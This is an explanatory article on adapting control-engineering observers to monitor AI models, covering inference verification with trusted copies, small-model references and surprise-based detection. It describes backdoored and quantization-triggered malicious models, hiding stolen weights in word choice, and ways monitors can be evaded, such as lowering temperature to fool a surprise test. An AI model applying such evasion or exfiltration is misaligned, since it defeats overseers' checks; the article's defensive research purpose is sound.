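# Using reference models as observers to flag anomalous AI behavior

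## How an observer detects a fault, and what stands in for it in AI

Observer-based fault detection is a method from control engineering for detecting when a machine starts to behave abnormally. A computer runs a mathematical model of the machine alongside the real one and gives the model the same commands. It then subtracts the model's predicted output from the output the sensors measure. The difference stays near zero while the machine works normally and grows when, for example, a motor weakens or a sensor drifts. *An alternative paradigm of fault diagnosis in dynamic systems* (2022) describes observers as still the major tool for diagnosing faults in automatic control systems, even though machine learning now dominates research on fault diagnosis.

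Developers of frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models, face a related problem. A model that behaved well in testing may behave differently in use because of an attack on its inputs, a flaw left over from training, or a cause nobody foresaw. Often there is no list of bad behaviors to check against. A trusted reference might do for such a model what an observer does for a machine. Whether it can depends largely on what could serve as the reference and which parts of the engineers' mathematics still hold for a language model.

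### The observer and its residual

Control engineers call the machine being monitored the plant. *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (Varga, 2018) sorts the signals around a plant into five groups. The control inputs u are the known commands, and the outputs y are the measurements. Disturbances d, such as wind on an aircraft, and noise w, such as sensor jitter, affect the plant but are not measured. The fifth group is the faults f, which the monitor is meant to detect. The monitor receives only u and y, so it must infer f from them.

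The plant also has a state x, the set of numbers that sums up its present condition. Wang, Esna Ashari and colleagues (2013), in *Credible Autocoding of Fault Detection Observers*, work with a laboratory helicopter that has six state variables, two commands and three measured outputs. If time runs in steps numbered k, and the plant is linear, its behavior follows two equations:

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) + E f(k)

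y(k) = C x(k)

The matrix A describes how the state evolves by itself, B how the commands act on it, E where a fault enters, and C which parts of the state the sensors report. The standard observer, named after the engineer David Luenberger, keeps a running estimate x̂ of the state:

x̂(k+1) = A x̂(k) + B u(k) + L(y(k) − C x̂(k))

The first two terms repeat the plant's equation without the fault. The last term corrects the estimate in proportion to the prediction error, called the residual, r(k) = y(k) − C x̂(k). The matrix L, called the gain, sets the strength of the correction.

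Subtracting the observer's equation from the plant's gives the behavior of the estimation error e = x − x̂:

e(k+1) = (A − LC) e(k) + E f(k), with r(k) = C e(k)

The commands cancel out of the error equation because the observer receives the same ones as the helicopter, so climbing, hovering or turning does not change the residual. If the designer chooses L so that A − LC is stable, meaning that errors shrink from step to step, the residual decays to zero whenever f is zero. Without disturbances, a lasting residual would therefore indicate a fault. *Dynamic threshold computation in fault detection for discrete-time linear systems*, by Liu, Wang and colleagues, carries the disturbance terms through the same subtraction, and they remain in the error equation alongside the fault. Real residuals therefore never settle at exactly zero, so a detector needs a threshold.

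Wang and colleagues model a fault in which a worn actuator delivers only part of each command. The size of the fault is therefore proportional to the command, and the fault produces no residual while the command is zero.

### What the gain does to a fault

A plant with a single state variable shows how much the correction matters. Picture a tank that loses a tenth of its contents at every step and receives a metered inflow u. The fault is an extra inflow f that no meter records, and the level sensor is perfect:

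x(k+1) = 0.9 x(k) + u(k) + f, with y = x

The error equation becomes e(k+1) = (0.9 − L) e(k) + f. Setting e(k+1) equal to e(k) shows that the residual settles at f/(0.1 + L). A fault of 1 gives a residual of 5 when L = 0.1 and 2 when L = 0.4.

The estimate has absorbed the missing part. With no metered inflow, a fault of 1 raises the true level to 10. The weakly corrected observer estimates the level at 5. The strongly corrected one follows the sensor up to 8, so its estimate includes most of the fault's effect as if it were ordinary behavior.

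A larger gain also damps random noise, but not enough for a lower threshold to make up the loss. Suppose that every step adds random inflow with a standard deviation of 1. We can score the detector by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The figures below are for a single reading of the settled residual, with normally distributed noise.

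| Gain L | Estimate when the true level is 10 | Residual from a fault of 1 | Standard deviation of the residual | AUROC of one reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 2.29 | 0.999 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 5 | 1.67 | 0.98 |
| 0.4 | 8 | 2 | 1.15 | 0.89 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.76 |

When the plant's own output strongly corrects an observer, the observer follows the fault and shows less of it. In this example, averaging 19 successive readings at L = 0.9 makes up for the loss, separating faulty from healthy exactly as well as one reading at L = 0. This works because the unrecorded inflow disturbs the level anew at every step.

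Switching off the correction does not always work either. The helicopter's dynamics are unstable, so an uncorrected estimate would drift from the truth even without a fault. Some faults also change how a system fluctuates without changing its average. *Detectability of Subtle Anomalies in Dynamical Systems via Log-Likelihood Ratio* (Penacho Riveiros, Barreau and Bastianello, 2026) compares three observers on one such fault, a rise in friction. The observer with no correction and the one using the Kalman gain, which minimizes the average squared residual, both detected the fault poorly. The third used a gain chosen for detection and did much better, although it predicted less accurately, with twice the Kalman observer's average squared residual. The test treats successive readings as independent, so part of the gap may come from the test rather than the observers.

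In one case, the gain makes no lasting difference. Meseguer, Puig and Escobet's *Robust Fault Detection Linear Interval Observers Avoiding the Wrapping Effect* (2008) examines plants whose parameters the engineer knows only to within an interval. The gain changes both the residual from a fault and the residual from modelling error. Once both have settled, the smallest detectable fault is the same for every gain. In the tank, if the true retention were 0.91 instead of 0.9, the mismatch at a level of 10 would act like an unrecorded inflow of 0.1. Any L would shrink it in the same proportion as a real fault, so the engineer would have to improve the model rather than adjust L.

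### From the plant to the language model

A large language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a sampling procedure picks one, and that token becomes part of the input for the next step. Before it computes the probabilities, the network computes activations, which are long vectors of numbers that represent the input at each layer. *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) describes how the network then projects its last vector onto the vocabulary and converts the result into probabilities.

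This loop already looks like a plant. Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, write it as a discrete-time dynamical system whose state is the window of recent tokens. Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), in *When control meets large language models*, a survey, instead take the activations as the state, the input tokens as the control input and the token probabilities as the output. For monitoring, the useful choice depends on what the monitor can read. The parts correspond roughly like this:

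| Control theory | In the tank | In a monitored AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Metered inflow | Prompt, earlier context, results returned by tools |
| Output | Measured level | Tokens, actions or activations |
| Noise | Random inflow | Randomness in sampling |
| Disturbance | Rain through an open lid | Legitimate novelty: an unusual request, or a skill that the reference lacks |
| Fault | Unrecorded inflow | A backdoor that fires, or instructions from an attacker that take over the task |
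| Residual | Level minus estimate | Surprise, KL divergence, or distance between activations |

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) assigns the roles differently, treating the model as the controller and the software it operates as the plant. This suits a monitor meant to keep the software out of forbidden states, whichever model operates it. To detect a change in the model itself, a monitor has to treat the model as the plant.

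The row for disturbances will cause the most trouble. Varga remarks that even for machines there is no clear distinction between disturbance and noise, and that engineers often treat unmodeled effects as noise. With AI models, disturbances are also hard to distinguish from faults. A frontier model produces a large residual when it solves a problem in a way no earlier model would have tried, but also when it sabotages the solution.

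Surprise, one of the residuals in the table, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reference gave to the token or action that occurred. With natural logarithms, a token given a probability of one half has a surprise of 0.69, and a token given one in a hundred has a surprise of 4.6. Surprise does not fall to zero in a healthy system. If a model chooses evenly between two phrasings, even a perfect reference records 0.69 at every such choice. A large surprise may just mean that the question had many good answers.

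KL divergence removes that background. It is the average log-likelihood ratio between two distributions. Here, that is the logarithm of the ratio of the monitored model's probability for a token to the reference's, averaged over the tokens the monitored model produces. It is zero when the two agree, and it governs how fast the best possible test can tell them apart. Suppose the reference splits two options 50–50 and the monitored model splits them 60–40. The divergence is 0.02 per choice, and it takes about 230 choices on average to build up odds of a hundred to one that the two differ. Small deviations in machines also take many measurements to detect. When Penacho Riveiros and colleagues simulated a stabilized double pendulum with slightly altered joints, their detector at first picked the worse of two candidate models about half the time. Its error rate fell below 5% only after tens of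 thousands of measurements.

A backdoor is behavior that someone has trained a model to show only when a particular trigger is present, such as an odd phrase in the prompt. Without the trigger, the model doesn't deviate, like the worn actuator at zero command, so no observer can find a residual. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when the trigger is present, the activations jump abnormally from one layer to the next, which a monitor can measure.

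Language models have no gain matrix, but anyone who builds a reference must still choose how much the monitored model's output corrects it. If the reference reads the monitored model's transcript and predicts only the next token, the measured output resets its estimate at every step, as in the row for L = 0.9. If it instead writes its own answer from the same prompt without seeing the transcript, it is running at L = 0. That was the most sensitive setting in the tank, because the effect of any random inflow fades by a tenth per step. In text, nothing guarantees that differences fade. One differently sampled word can send two healthy runs toward different answers, and they may never converge again.

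Token-by-token comparison therefore tends to need the strong correction, which has the same drawback here as in the tank example. Once a model has written half of a malicious function, the other half may be the most natural continuation, so a reference model that is given the first half may assign the rest a high probability. Averaging over many tokens helps less than averaging did in the tank if the deviation is concentrated in the few tokens where the model began to write malicious code.

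Because u cancels in the error equation only when both systems receive it, the reference must receive everything that the monitored model receives. Liu, Soatto and colleagues proved that several different internal trajectories can produce the same text when the user can't see the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's text. A reference without those instructions would flag the monitored model for following them, or would miss a difference that shows only in the activations.

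### What can serve as the reference

Engineers get their comparison signal either from duplicate hardware or from a mathematical model. Meseguer, Puig and Escobet compared the two options when building a fault detector for the level sensors in Barcelona's sewers, a network of about 1,500 kilometers. Duplicates are preferred in aircraft, but across a sewer network they are very expensive and add maintenance work, so the researchers chose a model. They kept it deliberately simple, treating each part of the network as a reservoir, because the accurate equations for open-channel flow take too much computing to run live. For a district with 14 level sensors, this gave them 12 relations that readings from working sensors should satisfy.

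There are four kinds of reference for AI. A copy of the monitored model with the same weights corresponds to the duplicate hardware. A smaller or older model that its developers have more reason to trust is closer to the crude reservoir, because it takes little compute to run and is wrong in many harmless ways. A fitted model is a statistical description of the monitored model's activations on inputs believed to be normal. A behavioral baseline records what a model or agent usually does, such as which tools it calls and how often. Not every operator can obtain all four. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* lists the need for a trusted clean model, running in lockstep with the monitored one, among the assumptions that limit existing monitors when the model comes from an outside supplier.

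### Where the analogy strains

The engineers in these examples derived their equations from physics, using conservation of mass for the reservoir and mechanics for the helicopter. From A, B and C they can prove that a healthy residual dies away. A language model has no such equations of motion. Its weights determine the computation exactly, but the only known description of what the network does with an input is the network itself, with its billions of parameters. Nosrati and colleagues also point out that a language model's state is discrete and grows with every token, while the state in a classical equation keeps a fixed size. Because there is no matrix A − LC to test for stability, the operator has to measure how large a healthy model's residual gets, on inputs that may not resemble later ones. For linear plants, whether a fault is detectable at all depends on the rank of certain matrices,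 and these conditions carry over to language models only in part.

Penacho Riveiros and colleagues could also predict the effect of each fault they studied. They took the derivative of the plant's equations with respect to friction, so they knew which pattern to look for. Nobody can take the derivative of a language model with respect to dishonesty, so we can't predict the pattern dishonesty would produce this way.

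The harder problem is that no one has specified a language model's healthy state precisely enough to subtract it from the model's behavior. Varga defines a fault as an unexpected variation that breaks the specification limits for normal operation, and those limits are written before the machine is switched on. For the helicopter, f = 0 means that the actuators deliver what the controller commands. A language model, by contrast, may never have been healthy. If an attacker planted a backdoor during training, an exact copy of the model has the same backdoor and responds to the same trigger, so the residual is zero.

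## Re-running the model with an exact trusted copy

An exact copy shares any backdoor in the monitored model's weights, but the text a user receives also depends on the chips, the compiled code, the numerical precision and the procedure that samples each token. A bug or an intruder can change any of these without changing the weights. A second copy on trusted hardware is the most accurate observer available for detecting such faults, because it computes the function the monitored model should compute, with no modeling error.

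Researchers call this task inference verification, where inference means running a trained model. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a test between two parties. A provider runs the model and returns text. A verifier has the same weights and a specification of how the provider should run them, including the precision, the sampling settings and the random seed, which initializes the random-number generator. The verifier must decide whether the text differs from what the specification would produce by more than harmless numerical noise. The two parties can be separate companies, or a developer can check its own servers.

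### Why two honest runs disagree

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so a long sum can come out slightly differently depending on which numbers the computer adds first. GPUs, the chips that run most large models, split such sums into pieces. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that the order of addition depends partly on the batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together. Batch size changes constantly, and a different size can lead the software to select a routine that adds in a different order. The content of the other requests in the batch had no effect.

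When Cankaya fixed the batch size, the chip type, the software and the way the model was split across chips, repeated runs produced bit-identical results, even on different chips of the same type. The only true randomness came from a few routines for models with integer weights, where parallel threads add to the same total in whatever order they finish.

The tiny rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, and the texts then diverge. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test that ran the same prompt through a large Qwen model 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token. The runs produced 80 different texts. The verifier therefore has to run the copy on the provider's text instead of having it generate its own answer.

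### Replaying the text with the same seed

Karvonen and colleagues named their method Token-DiFR, short for Token-Divergence-From-Reference. It relies on a common way of sampling, the Gumbel-max trick. For each candidate token i, the model computes a raw score, the logit ℓ(i). The sampler draws a random number g(i) from a bell-like, lopsided distribution named after the statistician Emil Gumbel, and forms a total:

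z(i) = ℓ(i) + T g(i)

The procedure outputs the token with the highest total. T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. At T = 1, the procedure picks each token with exactly the probability the model assigns to it. All the randomness comes from the numbers g(i), which anyone who knows the seed can regenerate.

Once the provider has finished, the verifier feeds the prompt and the whole text to the copy in a single pass. The copy can process every position in parallel because it doesn't have to wait for its own next token. At each position, the verifier adds the same random numbers to the copy's logits and finds the token t̂ with the highest total. The residual is the gap between that token and the token t* that the provider returned:

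δ = z(t̂) − z(t*)

The gap is zero when the two tokens agree. Many samplers discard improbable tokens before drawing one, and if the copy would have discarded the provider's token, the gap is infinite. The verifier therefore caps each gap, then averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold calibrated on a set of honest runs.

The trusted copy is a strongly corrected observer, so an anomaly may leave only a small residual. But running the copy with the same random seed as the model is like installing a meter on the tank's random inflow. Most of the noise cancels, as the effect of the commands did, so even a small residual stands out.

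Suppose that a model is completing a sentence about the weather at T = 1 and has three candidates:

| Candidate | Provider's logit | Copy's logit | Shared random number | Provider's total | Copy's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | 2.00 | 2.01 | 0.30 | 2.30 | 2.31 |
| cloudy | 1.50 | 1.49 | 1.20 | 2.70 | 2.69 |
| wet | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 |

The logits differ slightly because of rounding, but both machines select "cloudy", so the gap is zero. The gap would have been 2.69 − 2.31 = 0.38 if the provider had returned "sunny", and 3.09 if it had returned "wet".

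A compressed version of the model could cause such an error. If its logits were 2.40, 1.30 and 0.10, its totals would be 2.70, 2.50 and −0.30, and it would return "sunny". Rounding alone causes an error only when two totals are nearly equal. For example, if the random number for "cloudy" were 0.81, "cloudy" would win by 0.01 at the provider and lose by 0.01 in the copy, for a gap of 0.01.

Surprise would have ranked these tokens in the opposite order. The copy gives the wrong token, "sunny", a probability of 0.58 and the honest token, "cloudy", 0.34, so their surprises are 0.55 and 1.07. Without the seed, the verifier can't know that this draw should have produced the less likely word.

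### How many tokens it takes

Karvonen and colleagues tested three open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They generated answers to 2,000 prompts under honest conditions, then repeated this with one setting wrong at a time. They report that over 98% of tokens match exactly between an honest provider and the verifier, though the rate fell to 97% for the largest model when the provider used an older type of GPU.

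One of the wrong settings was 4-bit quantization, which stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. This saves money and slightly degrades the model, so a dishonest provider might do it secretly. About 93% of the tokens from the quantized 30B model still matched, which makes any single token weak evidence. The AUROC rises as the verifier averages over more tokens:

| Tokens averaged | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
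|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.9999 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| 300 | 1.0000 | 0.9993 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.77 |

These figures are for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models. The cache holds intermediate results for earlier tokens, and storing it in 8 bits is a milder change than quantizing the weights. At 300 tokens (a few paragraphs of text), the 4-bit fault is already almost perfectly separable.

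Karvonen and colleagues also simulated a bug that ignored the logits 1% of the time and instead chose at random between the two most likely tokens. For the 30B model, the average gap did not separate buggy runs from honest ones. When they set all but the most extreme gaps to zero before averaging, they detected the bug perfectly with 10,000 tokens. They recommend using several ways of summarizing the gaps, since the best one depends on the fault.

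Measuring the copy's average surprise needs no shared seed, but it took roughly five to ten times as many tokens as Token-DiFR to detect faults such as quantization. A provider running the 4-bit Llama model could also evade this test just by lowering the temperature to 0.89, which restored the expected average surprise and left the test close to chance, while Token-DiFR still detected the quantization.

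### Comparing activations instead of tokens

Token-DiFR records a zero whenever the tokens agree, even if the computations that produced them differed. Activation-DiFR, from the same paper, compares the activations, which differ slightly at every token if the weights differ. Sending thousands of numbers per token would use a lot of bandwidth, so both parties multiply the activations by the same random matrix, which compresses them into a few numbers while roughly preserving distances. The provider sends these numbers, and the verifier measures their distance from the ones computed with the trusted copy.

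With this residual, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantization of the 30B model with an AUROC of 0.9997. Detecting the 8-bit cache took up to about 20 tokens. The parties don't need to share a sampling seed, and the extra data can be less than half a byte per token when both use the same GPU type.

Activation-DiFR doesn't check the sampling, so a provider could write any text it liked, run the correct model over it and send fingerprints that match perfectly. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend using the two methods together where the stakes are high.

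### Different GPUs hide small faults

In the last column of the table, even 10,000 tokens weren't enough to detect a temperature of 1.1 reliably. When Karvonen and colleagues limited false alarms to 1%, the detector did no better than chance. The arithmetic of the sampler explains much of this. A provider at temperature 1.1 returns t* because its total, ℓ(t*) + 1.1 g(t*), is the highest. Subtracting this condition from the copy's totals at temperature 1.0 gives an upper limit on the gap:

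δ ≤ 0.1 × (g(t*) − g(t̂))

The random numbers for two leading candidates usually differ by at most a few units, so the gap is usually at most a few tenths. Excluding tokens that the copy would have discarded, 99.9% of the measured gaps at temperature 1.1 were 0.21 or less.

The corresponding figure was 0.01 when an honest provider used the same H200 GPUs as the verifier, and 4.02 when it used older A100s. With matching GPUs, the temperature fault was clearly visible within a few thousand tokens. A verifier who accepts both kinds of GPU must include both in the calibration set, and the harmless gaps from the A100s are far larger than those from the temperature fault.

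The two smaller models hardly showed this problem. Karvonen and colleagues couldn't tell whether the problem came from the 30B model's design or from the software that runs it. The model is a mixture of experts, meaning that each token passes through only some parts of the network, called experts. A small rounding difference may send a token to a different expert, which would make the discrepancy much larger.

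They also had to decide how much variation to accept as honest. For the 30B model, a second serving program, HuggingFace, produced gaps about as large as those from the 8-bit cache, even though it ran the same weights at full precision. They left it out of the main calibration set. When they put it back, the 8-bit cache also became hard to detect.

A similar ambiguity arose when they audited five companies that sell access to Llama 3.1 8B. They asked for the most probable token at every step, which requires no seed. One company, Groq, had a low score, consistent with the near-full precision it advertised. Two of the three with the highest scores, Cerebras and DeepInfra, used an older prompt format and system prompt, so the copy wasn't receiving the same input as the model it was checking. This probably explains much of the difference.

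### Removing the noise

One way to avoid these problems is to serve the model with routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, though this slows the server down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an overhead of 34%, compared with 61.5% for an earlier implementation by Thinking Machines Lab, whose routines LMSYS built on. Cankaya gives a lower figure for the Thinking Machines Lab routines, a loss of about 20% of throughput, and adds that DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for its own.

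Cankaya proposes leaving the server as it is and recording what the verifier needs to reproduce its rounding:

- the chip type
- the exact weights, in the format the provider uses
- the way the model is divided among chips
- the software versions
- the batch size at each pass

Only the last item changes from moment to moment, and it adds one whole number per pass. The verifier doesn't need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary processor. In one component of a small Qwen model, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values that Cankaya compared. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) likewise re-executes a GPU's matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor without loss of precision.

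With exact replay, the residual of a healthy system is zero, as in the ideal observer without disturbances, and any difference is a fault. The temperature problem would disappear. But the provider has to keep the log, and the method fails for routines that add numbers in a truly random order. Cankaya's program also doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, the design of most frontier models. Repeated runs of several such models on real GPUs did, however, agree exactly.

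### Calibrating at the precision in use

Quantization is a fault if the provider promised full precision, but the verifier has to allow for it if the customer agreed to a 4-bit model. *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level*, a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, examines quantization that the customer did not agree to.

*Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level* studies an attack that Egashira and colleagues published in 2024. The attacked model behaves like a clean one at full precision, but the rounding makes it malicious when someone quantizes it to 4 bits. It might then write insecure code, for example, or refuse harmless requests. The paper reports that Token-DiFR with a trusted full-precision reference wrongly flagged honest 4-bit deployments as adversarial with all three base models, both 4-bit formats and all three kinds of attack in the study.

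Precision-matched calibration fixed this by comparing a 4-bit deployment with a 4-bit baseline. Quantization then affects both models, so the remaining difference comes from the attacker's changes to the weights. With this correction, the test flagged all the malicious models in the study and none of the clean ones. The largest model appears to have had fewer than 3 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for frontier models.

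### The Anthropic bugs of 2025

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), describes two bugs. One degraded a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4, and the other affected some requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 from August 26 to September 5. The company said detailed user reports helped it find the causes.

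Anthropic's later technical report described three overlapping bugs (InfoQ, 2025). A routing error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour. Misconfigured servers corrupted token generation. A hidden bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chip, disrupted the selection of likely tokens in Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic admitted that the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*.

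Karvonen and colleagues cite the episode as a reason to verify inference, although they describe two of the bugs as one. Replay suits such faults well. Some of the corrupted answers contained Thai or Chinese characters in response to English prompts, and a healthy copy would have given those tokens very low totals. In the worst hour of the routing error, a random sample of just 30 Sonnet 4 requests would have had a more than 99% chance of including an affected one. Whether replay would have flagged that request depends on how much the wrong server changed the computation.

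Anthropic responded to the corrupted output by adding a test for unexpected characters before each deployment, according to a summary of its technical report, *A postmortem of three recent issues*. That test looks for a symptom the company has already seen, but comparing outputs with a trusted copy's could also reveal faults with symptoms nobody has thought of.

The compiler bug, though, would probably have gone undetected if the trusted copy had run on the same chips with the same compiler, because both would have made the same mistakes and the gap would have stayed near zero. A copy built with different software on different chips would have avoided the bug but added the numerical noise that hid the temperature fault. Anthropic runs Claude on several kinds of chip, so it could use a matching copy to detect small faults and a different one to detect faults in the shared software.

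### What replay costs

Replaying text is faster than generating it because the copy processes all the tokens in parallel. Karvonen and colleagues put the throughput gain at three to five times, and Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) put it at three to ten times in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*.

The saving applies only to the answer. The copy must also read the prompt, which costs as much as it did the first time. Cankaya cites usage data in which the average prompt has about 5,400 tokens and the average answer about 600. With a gain of three to five times on the answer, replaying such a request would cost roughly 70 to 85% as much as serving it, assuming the original server had no stored results for the prompt.

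Verifiers can therefore check a random sample. If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks k of them exactly, the chance of catching at least one is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Running 3,200 checks gives a 96% chance of catching a provider that misreports one record in a thousand. Cankaya estimates that this takes about a hundred-thousandth of the computing needed for a day's traffic at OpenRouter, a large marketplace for access to models. The number of checks needed doesn't grow with total traffic.

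Sampling works for faults that recur. If only one record in ten thousand is false, the same 3,200 checks have a 27% chance of finding one, and they would almost certainly miss a single tampered answer among millions. An operator who worries about rare events has to replay all the traffic, or at least every answer that leads to a consequential action. The ICML 2026 version of *DiFR* points out that a shared seed lets a verifier check any logged request retroactively.

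### Faults that the copy reproduces

Rinberg and colleagues apply the same replay to a server that an attacker controls. The attacker steals the model's weights by hiding them in the choice of words in ordinary answers, and replay limits how much data each token can carry. The researchers note that their scheme does not help if the model reveals its own weights as part of its intended behavior. The copy would then choose the same words, and the residual would be zero.

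The same is true of anything else the weights produce, whether a deliberate flaw in a program or obedience to an attacker's instructions in a web page. Token-DiFR and Activation-DiFR detect when something other than the intended weights and settings produced the output, so they can't catch bad behavior from a model that is running exactly as specified.

A matching replay still helps someone investigate a harmful answer, because it means the cause is probably the original weights or the input rather than a tampered sampler or substituted weights.

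Precision-matched calibration caught malicious behavior that came from the weights, but only because the verifier had a clean model to compare with. If the verifier had quantized the attacker's model and used that as the reference, both models would have misbehaved in the same way. A reference can reveal a bad disposition only if it responds differently from the monitored model to the same input, which requires different weights. The residual then also includes legitimate differences between the two models.

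## Predicting a frontier model with a smaller model

A small model from another developer has different weights from the frontier model, so the two probably don't share backdoors. The small model also takes little enough compute to run on every transcript. But the frontier model has more knowledge and reasons better, so the monitor has to distinguish disagreements caused by a fault from those caused by the difference in ability.

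### What average surprise contains

Suppose that at one point in a text, the monitored model picks option i with probability p(i), and the reference gives that option probability q(i). The average surprise is:

S = −Σ p(i) log q(i)

Adding and subtracting log p(i) inside the sum splits this into two parts:

S = −Σ p(i) log p(i) + Σ p(i) log(p(i)/q(i)) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p) is the monitored model's own entropy, the surprise that would remain even with a perfect reference. KL(p‖q) is the divergence between the two models. It stays above zero even without a fault because a weaker reference won't predict every probability exactly, just as the residual stayed above zero when the tank's retention rate was wrong.

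For example, suppose a frontier model is fixing a program and chooses among three possible repairs with probabilities p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). It usually avoids the second because that repair leaves a security hole. The small model gives the third repair a lower probability because it is clumsy, but rates the first two equally, so q = (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). The small model's average surprise is 0.99 nats (units of the natural logarithm). The divergence between p and q accounts for 0.18 nats, and the entropy of p accounts for the rest.

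Suppose a fault swaps the first two probabilities, so that the model usually leaves the security hole unfixed. The table also includes a cruder fault that makes the model choose the second repair every time.

| Monitored model | Probabilities | Surprise of the small reference | Divergence from the small reference | Surprise of a perfect reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
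| First two swapped | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 1.43 |
| Always the second | 0, 1, 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1.61 |

The swap does not change the small model's average surprise, but with a perfect reference, where q equals the healthy p, it raises average surprise from 0.80 to 1.43. In general, moving an amount m of probability from option a to option b changes average surprise by m log(q(a)/q(b)). The swap moves 0.5, so the change is 0.5 × log 3.5 = 0.63 for the perfect reference and 0.5 × log 1 = 0 for the small model. A fault therefore changes average surprise only if the reference assigns different probabilities to the options involved.

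The cruder fault lowers the small model's surprise because it eliminates the monitored model's entropy. An operator who can read the monitored model's probabilities can subtract the entropy from the surprise and would then see the divergence rise from 0.18 to 0.92, but would still not detect the swap.

An operator could also measure the usual divergence on healthy text and raise an alarm only when divergence rises above that level. This wouldn't reveal the swap either, but it would correct for any constant part of the gap.

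### How closely a small model follows a large one

Measurements on DeepSeek's R1 models show that the gap depends heavily on the task. In *R2R*, Fu, Ge and colleagues (2025) had a 32-billion-parameter model answer about 2,000 queries, producing 7.6 million tokens. They then fed the text to a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family and checked, at each position, whether the smaller model's most probable next token matched the larger model's.

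Some mismatches were harmless, such as "let us" for "let's". To find the others, the researchers had the large model finish the sentence from each of the two tokens, and a third model judged whether the difference changed the meaning or reasoning.

| Type of query | Next token differs | Difference changes the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Math | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| Code | 10.3% | 4.7% |
| Question answering | 20.2% | 9.7% |
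| All | 10.8% | 4.9% |

If users ask fewer math questions and more general ones, the mismatch rate can triple even without a fault. A threshold calibrated on math would flag normal answers to general questions, and a threshold loose enough for general questions could miss faults in math.

The small model matches the large one closely for its size, but a normal answer of 1,000 tokens still contains about 50 places where the small model's choice would have changed the meaning. A sabotaged line of code might add only a few more. These two models are also closely related, so an unrelated small model would probably differ from the large one more often.

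The agreement depends on the small model reading the large model's text. When each model wrote its own solutions to AIME competition math problems, their final answers differed on 45% of the problems. The observer is strongly corrected when it reads the large model's text and uncorrected when it writes its own.

Many operators already run a small model beside a large one to save time. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Each proposed token is accepted with probability min(1, p/q), where p is the probability the large model gives the token and q is the probability the draft model gives it, so the acceptance rate measures how well the draft model predicts the large one. That rate is 70% in the example above, both before and after the swap.

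*Scaling Laws for Speculative Decoding* (2025) reports that acceptance improves with the logarithm of the draft model's capacity. Each doubling in size therefore adds roughly the same improvement but takes twice as much compute as the last. *Speculative Decoding Scaling Laws (SDSL)* (2026) reports that the draft models that give the fastest service are typically tens to hundreds of times smaller than the large model. An operator could log rejections as a residual with almost no extra compute, but the draft model would be sized for speed rather than detection.

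### Dividing by expected surprise

Some texts are hard for any model to predict. Researchers met this problem when they tried to identify machine-written text by how predictable it is. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) call it the capybara problem in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*. They asked ChatGPT for a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist. A detector that is given only the answer, without the prompt, assigns the combination of words a very low probability and labels the text human-written.

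Their method, Binoculars, uses two models. A scoring model q reads the text, and its average surprise goes in the numerator. The denominator is the surprise that q would have recorded, on average, if a second model r had chosen each next token:

B = average of −log q(token) / average of −Σ r(i) log q(i)

If the topic is strange, both numbers rise. The capybara text had a surprise score of 2.20, well above the average for both human and machine writing, but its ratio was 0.73, below the threshold of 0.901, so the method correctly identified it as machine-written. Hans and colleagues used two versions of Falcon-7B and detected over 90% of ChatGPT's texts while wrongly flagging only 0.01% of human ones. (They call the scoring model the observer. *CrisisFake* (2026), which applies the method to posts about disasters, calls it the performer and gives the other model the name "observer".)

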